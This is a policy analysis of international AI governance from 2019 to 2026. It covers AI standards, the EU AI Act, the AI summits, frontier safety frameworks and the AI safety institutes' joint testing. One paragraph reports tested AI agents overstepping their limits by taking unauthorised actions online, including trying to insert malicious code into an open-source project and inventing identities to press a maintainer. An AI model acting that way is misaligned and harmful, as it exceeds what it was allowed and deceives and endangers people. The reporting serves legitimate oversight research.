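The standard also does not set a limit on risk. Two laboratories might each find that a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen. One laboratory's policy is to withhold any such model, while the other's is to release it behind a filter. In principle, both could be certified if each assessed the risk, recorded its decision and followed its own procedures. An auditor would catch a laboratory that ignored its policy, which is useful, but would not necessarily object to a weak policy.

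### Standards with legal force in the European Union

Governments can shape AI standards rather than wait for the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* describes a range of government involvement, with states that develop their own standards at one end. The EU takes a middle course, in which lawmakers set the requirements and standards bodies supply the technical detail.

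The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists requirements for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Many are broad. For instance, a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. A harmonised standard is a European standard, written at the European Commission's request, that turns such a requirement into something an engineer can test.

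Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that the company's system meets the parts of the law that the standard covers, unless they find evidence to the contrary. The standard is voluntary, so a company can show in some other way that it obeys the law, but it then has to build and defend its own case. For most companies, following the standard will be the cheapest way to comply.

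This is the strongest example so far of a law giving force to AI standards, and it has exposed two difficulties.

Europe's AI standards have taken longer than planned. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed its deadline of the end of April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let the most delayed drafts skip the separate final vote if they did well in the public consultation, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

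The delay in the standards led to a change in the law. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. AI Governance Handbook describes the Act as reshaped by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in May 2026. The package postponed the rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Commission had argued for a postponement partly because companies would otherwise have had to comply without standards.

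The other difficulty is that Europe adopted only some of the international standards. JTC 21 adopted SC 42's standards on terminology and on machine learning systems, but for the quality management system that the Act requires, it began a new standard, prEN 18286, instead of using ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks in light of its own objectives, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of those objectives.

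The EU AI Act, the first big AI law to rely on standards, created demand for European standards. Trade law may not prevent the EU from using them, because the EU can argue that ISO/IEC 42001 falls under the WTO agreement's exception for inappropriate standards. The European standards may still spread abroad if companies find it easier to follow them everywhere, but other countries will have had no vote on them.

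### Why the Code of Practice came from elsewhere

None of these harmonised standards was written for the models behind products like ChatGPT. The Act calls these general-purpose models, because people can use them for many tasks. Lawmakers agreed on the rules for them only in December 2023, seven months after the Commission sent its request to the standards bodies. The obligations began in August 2025, far too soon for a normal standards project to finish.

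The Act therefore allows for a code of practice, which developers can rely on to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts led the drafting for roughly ten months, with comments from about a thousand participants, and published the code in July 2025.

The code's chapter on safety and security covers only models that could pose systemic risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations could do so. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to write a framework for managing severe risks, test its models for them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it.

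This chapter is the closest thing that existed by 2026 to the safety process standard Cihon sketched in 2019. It deals with severe risks from the most capable models, covers a company's processes as well as its products, and rests on a law with a regulator to enforce it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions a separate public document in which the company applies its safety practices to specific regulatory obligations, including risk assessment, security controls and incident response.

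But the code is a regional instrument, and it came from outside the standards bodies. It also gives companies that follow it less legal protection than a harmonised standard would, because it carries no presumption of conformity. Working outside the standards bodies let the drafters move faster and draw on AI safety specialists who had never sat on a standards committee, but it left the code without the national votes and trade-law status that might have helped it spread beyond Europe.

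### Did standards become political?

Cihon warned that AI standards might grow more contentious, as telecommunications standards had. Governments did take more interest in them, and by 2024 the United States, China and the EU had all identified standards as critical to their technology strategies, according to Kerry's analysis for Brookings (2024). Kerry also warned that governments could damage the standards system by getting too involved, because its strength lies in work that starts with researchers and adapts as the technology changes.

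American policy moved in the direction Cihon had feared. A 2023 national strategy supported industry-led standards but treated them as a matter of both trade and competition with China. The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, complaining that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

In 2024, China's ministries called for more than 50 new national and industry standards on AI by 2026, and for Chinese participation in more than 20 international ones. In a document published the same year, the national cybersecurity standards committee told providers of generative AI to check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand and to reach a pass rate of at least 96 percent. No international body has produced a training standard of this kind, though the Chinese one is mainly concerned with keeping unlawful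 content out of the data.

National standards of this sort can also protect local companies. In 2019 Cihon noted a long-standing complaint that China's standards for cloud computing and industrial software differed from international ones to support domestic industry. Nobody had challenged those differences under WTO rules.

Business groups and some governments then began to worry about the number of separate efforts. The International Chamber of Commerce warned in *AI governance and standards* (2025) of overlaps, duplication and divergence in AI standards. For the same reason, the British official Paul Gaskell called in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* for the standards bodies to coordinate worldwide. In 2026 CEPA, a Washington think tank, described the result as a cacophony. Its examples included a Japanese-led safety project in the G7, a classified American benchmarking process that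 had started in June, and a set of principles from the UN's scientific panel.

Cihon was therefore right about the politics, but the rivalry did not take the form that the 5G comparison suggested. SC 42 kept publishing standards, with both the United States and China as members. This may be partly because its standards constrain nobody very much. A management standard lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so the great powers have little to fight over. Governments that wanted something stricter or closer to their own preferences wrote it domestically. Nobody has tried to put firm safety limits into an SC 42 standard, which would be a better test of the forecast.

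### Which AI companies take part

In 2019, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that follows SC 42. OpenAI now takes part in SC 42 too, and in a consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also lists several industry bodies, including groups that work on secure AI, labels for the origin of images, and internet protocols, as well as the Frontier Model Forum, which it founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

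That is a large change from the absence Cihon complained about, and it partly meets his first two recommendations. Its effect is harder to judge, since a seat on a committee doesn't show what a company argued for. Several of the bodies on OpenAI's list also write what Cihon called network standards, which companies have good commercial reasons to support anyway. For example, a common way for AI agents to connect to other software is useful to everyone who sells agents.

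The Appia Foundation, a newer project that OpenAI helped found and the Linux Foundation hosts, focuses on checking compliance. It is meant to turn international standards and other established frameworks into practical criteria that outside assessors can apply to models, infrastructure and applications. If one company trains a model, another hosts it and a third builds a product on it, each could then reuse the others' evidence of compliance. Cihon wrote more about who would enforce a standard than about how an auditor would tell whether a company had met it. Appia addresses the second problem, though its criteria can be no stricter than the standards and frameworks they are based on unless it adds its own requirements.

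### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

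Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had opposed it. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against an industry body. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more, according to Li Jia (李佳), in the Chinese account *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

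Li gives the fullest description of what the Authority would do. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and decide who is qualified to audit the laboratories. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

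The membership was also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face assessment in the first round, although their models could come under the standards later if they crossed a capability threshold that the Authority would set. Some people in the industry feared that this would let three companies decide what their competitors must do. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes responded to a worry by setting up a new organisation without solving the underlying problem.

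The model for the Authority is FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA works because the law obliges nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it. A federal agency must approve most of its rules, and FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. A standards authority without government backing would start with none of these powers. In July 2026, when a public body still seemed likely, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the viability of a FINRA-style regulator would depend on such design choices. Stan reported that by the end of September nobody had set out what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

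The three companies had not announced a launch by early December. By then they had joined Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX in a voluntary White House accord. All six agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who counts as a qualified or independent auditor. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so the complaint is in her interest, but the gap is real, and the Authority was supposed to fill it.

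The Authority matches only the first half of Cihon's advice on independent standards. Three companies that train some of the world's most capable models are well placed to write them, but none of the reports mentions a plan to hand the results over to ISO and IEC. Stan does report that OpenAI's Sam Altman called at the UN Security Council that month for both national and international standards, and that OpenAI had asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for self-improving AI.

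A transfer would also be awkward because the international bodies would let other countries, including China, comment and vote on the text, and the companies might not like the resulting version. Without a transfer, though, the text would probably have no special status in trade law.

### How far standards govern the most capable models

The leading laboratories now manage severe risks mostly by following documents they wrote themselves. These documents, called frontier safety frameworks, state which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what precautions it will take if a model has them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Many of the others followed promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

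These frameworks resemble Cihon's 2019 prototype quite closely, but each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks with international risk management standards and finds that they agree in some areas and differ in others. Such comparisons are an early step towards a common standard, because the committee writing it needs to know which practices companies already share.

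| Part of the 2019 prototype | Nearest equivalent in 2026 | International standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and record risks before starting | Risk and impact assessments under ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, within a scope the company chooses |
| Tiers of risk, with precautions for each | Companies' safety frameworks | No |
| Common measures of capability | Tests by companies and AI safety institutes | No |
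| Independent certification | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Yes, for the management system only |
| Monitoring of large computing projects | EU duty to report models above a computing threshold | No |

The international network of AI safety institutes has published guidance on evaluations, but this guidance comes from government bodies and has not gone through a vote of 40 or so national bodies, as a standard would. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) described standards as useful for making evaluations comparable and for informing companies of what regulators expect. It also found that people who agreed that standards for frontier AI were important often did not specify which type they meant. It described existing standards work as centred on market efficiency and ethics, as Cihon had five years earlier.

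No formal international standard specifies how a laboratory must train its most capable models, which dangerous abilities it must test for, or what test results should stop a release. Cihon had expected this outcome unless the AI community made a concerted effort. That effort went instead into company frameworks, a European code and a proposed American authority.

There were good reasons for this. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, and a committee that fixed a test in 2023 would probably have chosen one that newer models have made useless. A standard can partly avoid this problem by requiring a process, such as regular testing by outsiders, and leaving the tests themselves to a document that is easier to revise. SC 42 already works this way with ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion texts. But it has not required companies to stop when the tests go badly, and it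 is doubtful that the national bodies would agree to that while their governments are competing to lead in AI.

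## The AI summits from 2023 to 2026

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to stop work on a model in extreme cases if they could not make it safe enough. No SC 42 standard requires this. The summit was the second in an international series on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.

No treaty created these summits, and they have no permanent secretariat or fixed membership. One government offers to host, invites other governments and companies, and leads the drafting of a non-binding text. The next host starts again with its own officials. The Swiss government, for example, announced in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that it wanted to host the next summit, but left the decision to the meeting in New Delhi. Swiss ministries are now preparing the event at an estimated cost of 6 million Swiss francs, according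 to *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

Cihon and colleagues had expected small, informal groups of like-minded states to act quickly. The first summit was similarly informal, but its British hosts also invited China.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit in June 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration, which the British government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The United States and China both signed, and New Zealand joined a year later.

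The signatories focused on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. They recognised that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or by not doing what their makers intended. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies, which could differ. They also chose to work through existing international forums, so the declaration did not commit anyone to a new organisation.

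On the second day, a smaller group made a firmer agreement. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group included ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The governments agreed to develop their own ability to test advanced models, and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. China joined only the weaker agreement from the summit. This split resembled the separate treaties that Cihon and colleagues had considered for military AI.

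The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists much stricter rules that participants also discussed. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Another suggestion was to presume some models dangerous until their developers prove them safe. The participants agreed to return to these ideas in Seoul and Paris, but no later summit declaration adopted either.

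Britain delivered the two results that depended mostly on its own actions. It launched the first AI Safety Institute and commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI from an international group of experts.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit six and a half months later. Australia's Department of Industry (2024) published the summit's government texts under the title *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*. Leaders of the ten countries in the Bletchley testing group, along with the EU, signed the declaration. They also said they intended to link their safety institutes, which led to the Network that November. The day after the declaration was signed, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, but China signed neither text.

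The ministers described the dangers more specifically than the governments at Bletchley had. They named models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless developers took precautions, and hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit.

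No other summit text contains as clear a task for governments. But the ministers treated innovation and inclusivity as equal to safety, and much of their statement was about investment, skills and access to AI.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The companies' promises in Seoul went further than the governments' did. Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

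The policy database AGORA has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and to manage severe risks in these steps:

1. Assess the risks of a model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further precautions, explain how it chose them, and check how close its models are to them.
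3. Explain which precautions will keep the risks below the thresholds.
4. Continue developing or releasing a model that reaches a threshold only if the remaining risk would be below it. In the extreme, if no precautions are enough, do not develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies also promised to make staff responsible for these steps and to be open about how they carry them out. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but were still supposed to share more with trusted outsiders such as their home governments.

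A company might, for example, judge it intolerable for a model to give an amateur substantial help in making a dangerous virus. If tests showed that a new model could do this, the company could add filters and test it again. It could release the model if it judged that the filters worked. Otherwise, it would have to keep working on them or give up the model. The company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the filters are good enough. Governments and other outsiders may advise the company but cannot overrule it.

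Many companies were late or did less than they had promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, rated the signatories after the deadline and found that most had not fully kept their promises, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices. The remaining six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

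Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit can explain at most nine of the 12 frameworks. That is still a considerable effect for a voluntary promise. The effect was weakest in China, where diplomacy was most needed, since none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Mistral had not published one either, although by then it had signed the EU's code of practice, which requires one.

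Publishing a framework also doesn't stop a company from weakening it. In July 2026, outside reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme AI risks, examined nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported their finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Of those three, only DeepSeek had never signed the Seoul commitments.

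The reviewers relied mainly on public documents, and several were already known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the grades penalised companies that publish their models for others to adapt. These points affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of a framework.

The changes did not necessarily break the Seoul commitments. The companies had reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided that they explained their reasons in public. A company can therefore raise a threshold it finds inconvenient and continue its work.

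### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and participants from more than 100 countries attended. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains the final text and lists 58 signatory states, but Estonia appears twice, so the actual number is 57. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain refused. Four other countries that had signed at Bletchley are missing from the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

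The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. Observers also suspected that the Trump administration disliked the statement's language on diversity and inclusion, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. The British government gave a different reason for refusing to sign. It agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

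The signatories' priorities were access to AI, open competition, jobs and the environment. Nine countries started a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, and the summit discussed AI's energy use for the first time. On safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments that came out of them. The only risks they mentioned were to the integrity of information. They did not mention the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had planned to propose by then.

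According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity, and the Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green regretted the lack of progress on governance but welcomed the move away from the earlier focus on safety. People who thought Bletchley had neglected existing harms saw the broader agenda as an improvement.

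### New Delhi, February 2026, and the next hosts

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the Global South, and about 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. Its visitors included the leaders of Brazil, France and Spain, a senior White House official, and the heads of several AI companies. One participant reported in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* that hardly anyone came from China because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year.

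The declaration attracted more support than any earlier one. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as signatories. The United States and Britain returned, and China and Russia also signed.

The signatories took note of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, and a network of scientific institutions. They also recognised a shared library of tools and tests for trustworthy AI. All four are voluntary. The text deals with the security of AI systems and supports industry-led voluntary measures, but it does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

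AI companies separately made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, described in *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026). The summit also brought $200 billion in investment pledges, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It has two priorities, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). One is prosperity, and the other includes safe use, which is back on the agenda. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of the preparations. Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

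### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley has lasted longer than most of the summits' other work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs it. An interim version appeared at the Seoul summit and the first full edition in January 2025, followed by two shorter updates that year. The second full edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

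More than 100 experts contributed to that edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had the final say over the content. The report summarises evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. It makes no specific policy recommendations (Australia's Department of Industry, *Second key update*, 2025).

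The panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), had stalled without American support. The report fared better partly because it began under a more sympathetic American government. Its form also helped, since Britain commissioned it and provided the secretariat through its own AI institute, which let the project start without a new organisation or an agreement on who would pay.

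IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists China among the countries on the panel for the 2026 edition, but not the United States, which had backed the previous edition. The report was still published, whereas in 2019 American opposition had been enough to delay the whole panel.

One weakness of the report is that no government has to accept what Bengio and colleagues write. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, which is slow and sometimes waters down the wording, but makes the findings harder for them to dispute later. The report's secretariat also depends on a single country, and a British government with other priorities could close it.

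### Speed and depth

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed | 28 | 27 (ministers) | 57 | 90 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| African countries | 3 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Months since the last summit | – | 6.5 | 9 | 12 |
| Most severe danger named | Catastrophic harm | Chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | False information | None |

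The Bletchley Declaration came less than five months after Britain announced the summit and 58 days after it published the summit's objectives. The OECD's AI principles, which are also non-binding, took a year, and UNESCO's non-binding recommendation, a much longer text, took two. The Kyoto Protocol took a decade, but it is a less fair comparison because it set binding targets for developed countries, while the Bletchley signatories accepted no binding obligations.

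The series has since slowed down. Switzerland first announced its summit two years in advance, in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), and the event will take place 16 months after the New Delhi summit. An informal series can apparently become much slower without gaining any of the authority of a permanent institution.

The record mostly fits the trade-off between breadth and depth that Cihon and colleagues described. The most specific government text came from Seoul, where China did not sign, and the text with the most signatures hardly mentions danger. But the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, even though it had fewer signatories than New Delhi's, so the outcomes also depended on what the large powers wanted that year, not only on the number of countries.

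### Who took part and who set the agenda

China signed three of the four summit declarations, although it never joined the Global Partnership on AI. It was not part of the testing agreement at Bletchley or the ministers' plans for thresholds, which dealt most directly with dangerous models. Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish frameworks. The summits are therefore good evidence that China and the United States can endorse the same general statement, but weak evidence that they can agree on limits.

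Poorer countries gained more from the changes. Three African countries signed at Bletchley and 12 signed in New Delhi, where access to computing power and skills had become a central subject. A country that builds no frontier models has good reason to care more whether its schools and hospitals can afford AI than how an American laboratory tests its next model. From this point of view, the agenda moved towards what most of the world's governments wanted to discuss.

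Each new host could also change the subject of an event that heads of government already attended. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France called its an action summit, and India called its an impact summit. As CSIS points out, President Macron used the Paris summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI. India gained investment and prestige from hosting in New Delhi.

This is close to forum shopping, though Cihon and colleagues mainly pictured states moving an issue from one body to another. Here the forum stayed the same in name, but the issue changed. Britain's earlier creation of a new forum for frontier risks was more conventional, since the OECD, the G7 and the UN were all working on AI at the time.

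Roberts and colleagues argued in 2024 that large technology companies had also shaped the Bletchley summit by drawing attention away from the harms their products already caused and towards more speculative ones. The later summits complicate that account, because their focus on investment and voluntary measures probably suited companies better than Bletchley's focus on catastrophic risk, if companies mainly wanted to avoid regulation.

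Cihon and colleagues had worried that central institutions would be too brittle to adapt when AI changed. The summits had the opposite problem, because every host could start afresh. No one was responsible for unfinished work, and governments could drop the threshold proposals from Seoul without having to announce it.

### The case for and against informal summits

Supporters of the summits can point out that a treaty organisation would probably not exist yet. Negotiators would have needed years to agree on its powers, and the US Senate might then have refused to approve the treaty. Within seven months, the first two summits had produced a joint statement by the United States and China on catastrophic risk, the first safety institute, a scientific report and written promises from most leading AI companies. Informality also made failure less damaging. When the United States refused to sign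 in Paris, it had no organisation to leave, and it signed in New Delhi a year later.

The United States' return is less impressive than it sounds, because the declaration it endorsed contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted. A forum that countries can rejoin this easily may have little influence over what they do.

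Cihon's reasoning about enforced standards also supports the critics. A company may gain by breaking a promise not to develop a dangerous model, because the model may be valuable and competitors may build it anyway. The summits provided little besides publicity to outweigh that gain. If the reviewers in 2026 were right, four leading companies weakened their promises to pause as their models became more capable, which is when the promises would have started to constrain them.

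Summits can also take the place of action, a danger Cihon and colleagues had seen in powerless forums generally. It is hard to know how often this happened with AI, because Britain and the EU were building up testing bodies at the same time, and the EU also passed a law.

The EU's law suggests that summits and a treaty are not the only options. Several of the companies that signed in Seoul now have to assess and reduce severe risks if they want to sell their most capable models in Europe, and a regulator can enforce this requirement. The Seoul commitments may have made the law easier to introduce, since companies that had already written a safety framework had less reason to call the requirement impossible. On this view, voluntary promises are useful as a first draft of the law, but much less useful where no law follows.

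CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* is more dismissive, and argues that high-level summits may not deliver global governance any time soon. It predicts that rules will develop where organisations use AI, such as in banks and drug laboratories. That is plausible for credit decisions and medical tests, but those local rules would not cover a model that is dangerous before any bank or hospital buys it, which is the problem governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss.

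Some have also called for making the series more permanent. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions the hope that this would give the summits a clearer agenda and a more lasting effect. Even a small office with no authority could have asked the French hosts what had happened to the thresholds, or told the Indian hosts which companies had not yet delivered a promised framework. So far, METR and the Midas Project have done much of that work from outside the summits.

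## The network of AI safety institutes, 2024 to 2026

The AI summits had no permanent staff, but they encouraged governments to set up AI safety institutes, which keep working between meetings, testing advanced AI models and studying their risks. Since November 2024, ten members have cooperated through an international network, which has run joint tests and published guidance on measuring what AI models can do.

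### What a safety institute does

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to TIME, the two governments wanted the technical capacity to judge for themselves how safe the newest models were.

Leading AI companies have let the British institute test their models before release. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) explains that testers often reduce a model's safeguards and give it tools and internet access, because ordinary testing might miss its most dangerous abilities.

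In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access but had not actively monitored it. Its staff discovered the behaviour themselves, published an account and set out to change their methods.

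An institute can warn a company about a dangerous ability in its model, but it usually cannot make the company delay a release or improve its safeguards. It also needs the company's cooperation to see the next model, which gives it a reason to be careful about criticising the current one. Wählisch points out that the company can mention that a government tested its model without revealing what the testers found.

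Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its new mission gives more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness.

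### From Seoul to San Diego

The plan for a network dates from the Seoul summit. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a non-binding annex to their declaration, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. They listed ways their institutes might work together, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and building joint tests. They also intended to promote the development and adoption of international standards.

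The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not get seats of their own. The American government had announced in September that Kenya would be the last member for now, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

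China is the most important country outside the Network. It took part in the Bletchley Park summit, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*, but did not sign the Seoul texts that led to the Network. India is not a member either, although it has an institute and hosted the 2026 summit.

American officials hoped the Network would help avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). The 2020 analysis had used the same word, patchwork, to define fragmentation. The members agreed to work on safety research, good testing practice, common ways to interpret test results, and including more countries. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. About a third was to come from USAID, the American aid agency,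 which the Trump administration closed in 2025.

The members met in Vancouver in July 2025 and again in San Diego that December, when they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

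The American government was blunter about its aims, writing in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to advance technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

The new name may have helped keep the United States in the Network, since the Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. The Network avoided the brittleness that Cihon and colleagues had feared in a central institution, because it had no treaty to amend. But its members set out in 2024 to build a common understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them, and by 2026 their joint publications were mostly about how to run tests well.

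### The joint tests

The Network's members have run three joint testing exercises. In each, they were more interested in comparing methods than in judging the models.

| | October to November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | United States, Britain and Singapore led | All except the United States | All except the United States |
| **Models tested** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four, not named |
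| **Languages** | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| **Subject** | Arithmetic, reading, general knowledge | Safeguards against five kinds of harm | Agents: fraud, data leaks, hacking |

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the three tests were probably too easy to show differences between strong models. The tests still showed how much a result depends on who runs them.

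The institutes' scores on a set of school arithmetic problems differed by more than five percentage points, with Singapore measuring 89.9 percent. The teams compared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different rules to pick out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

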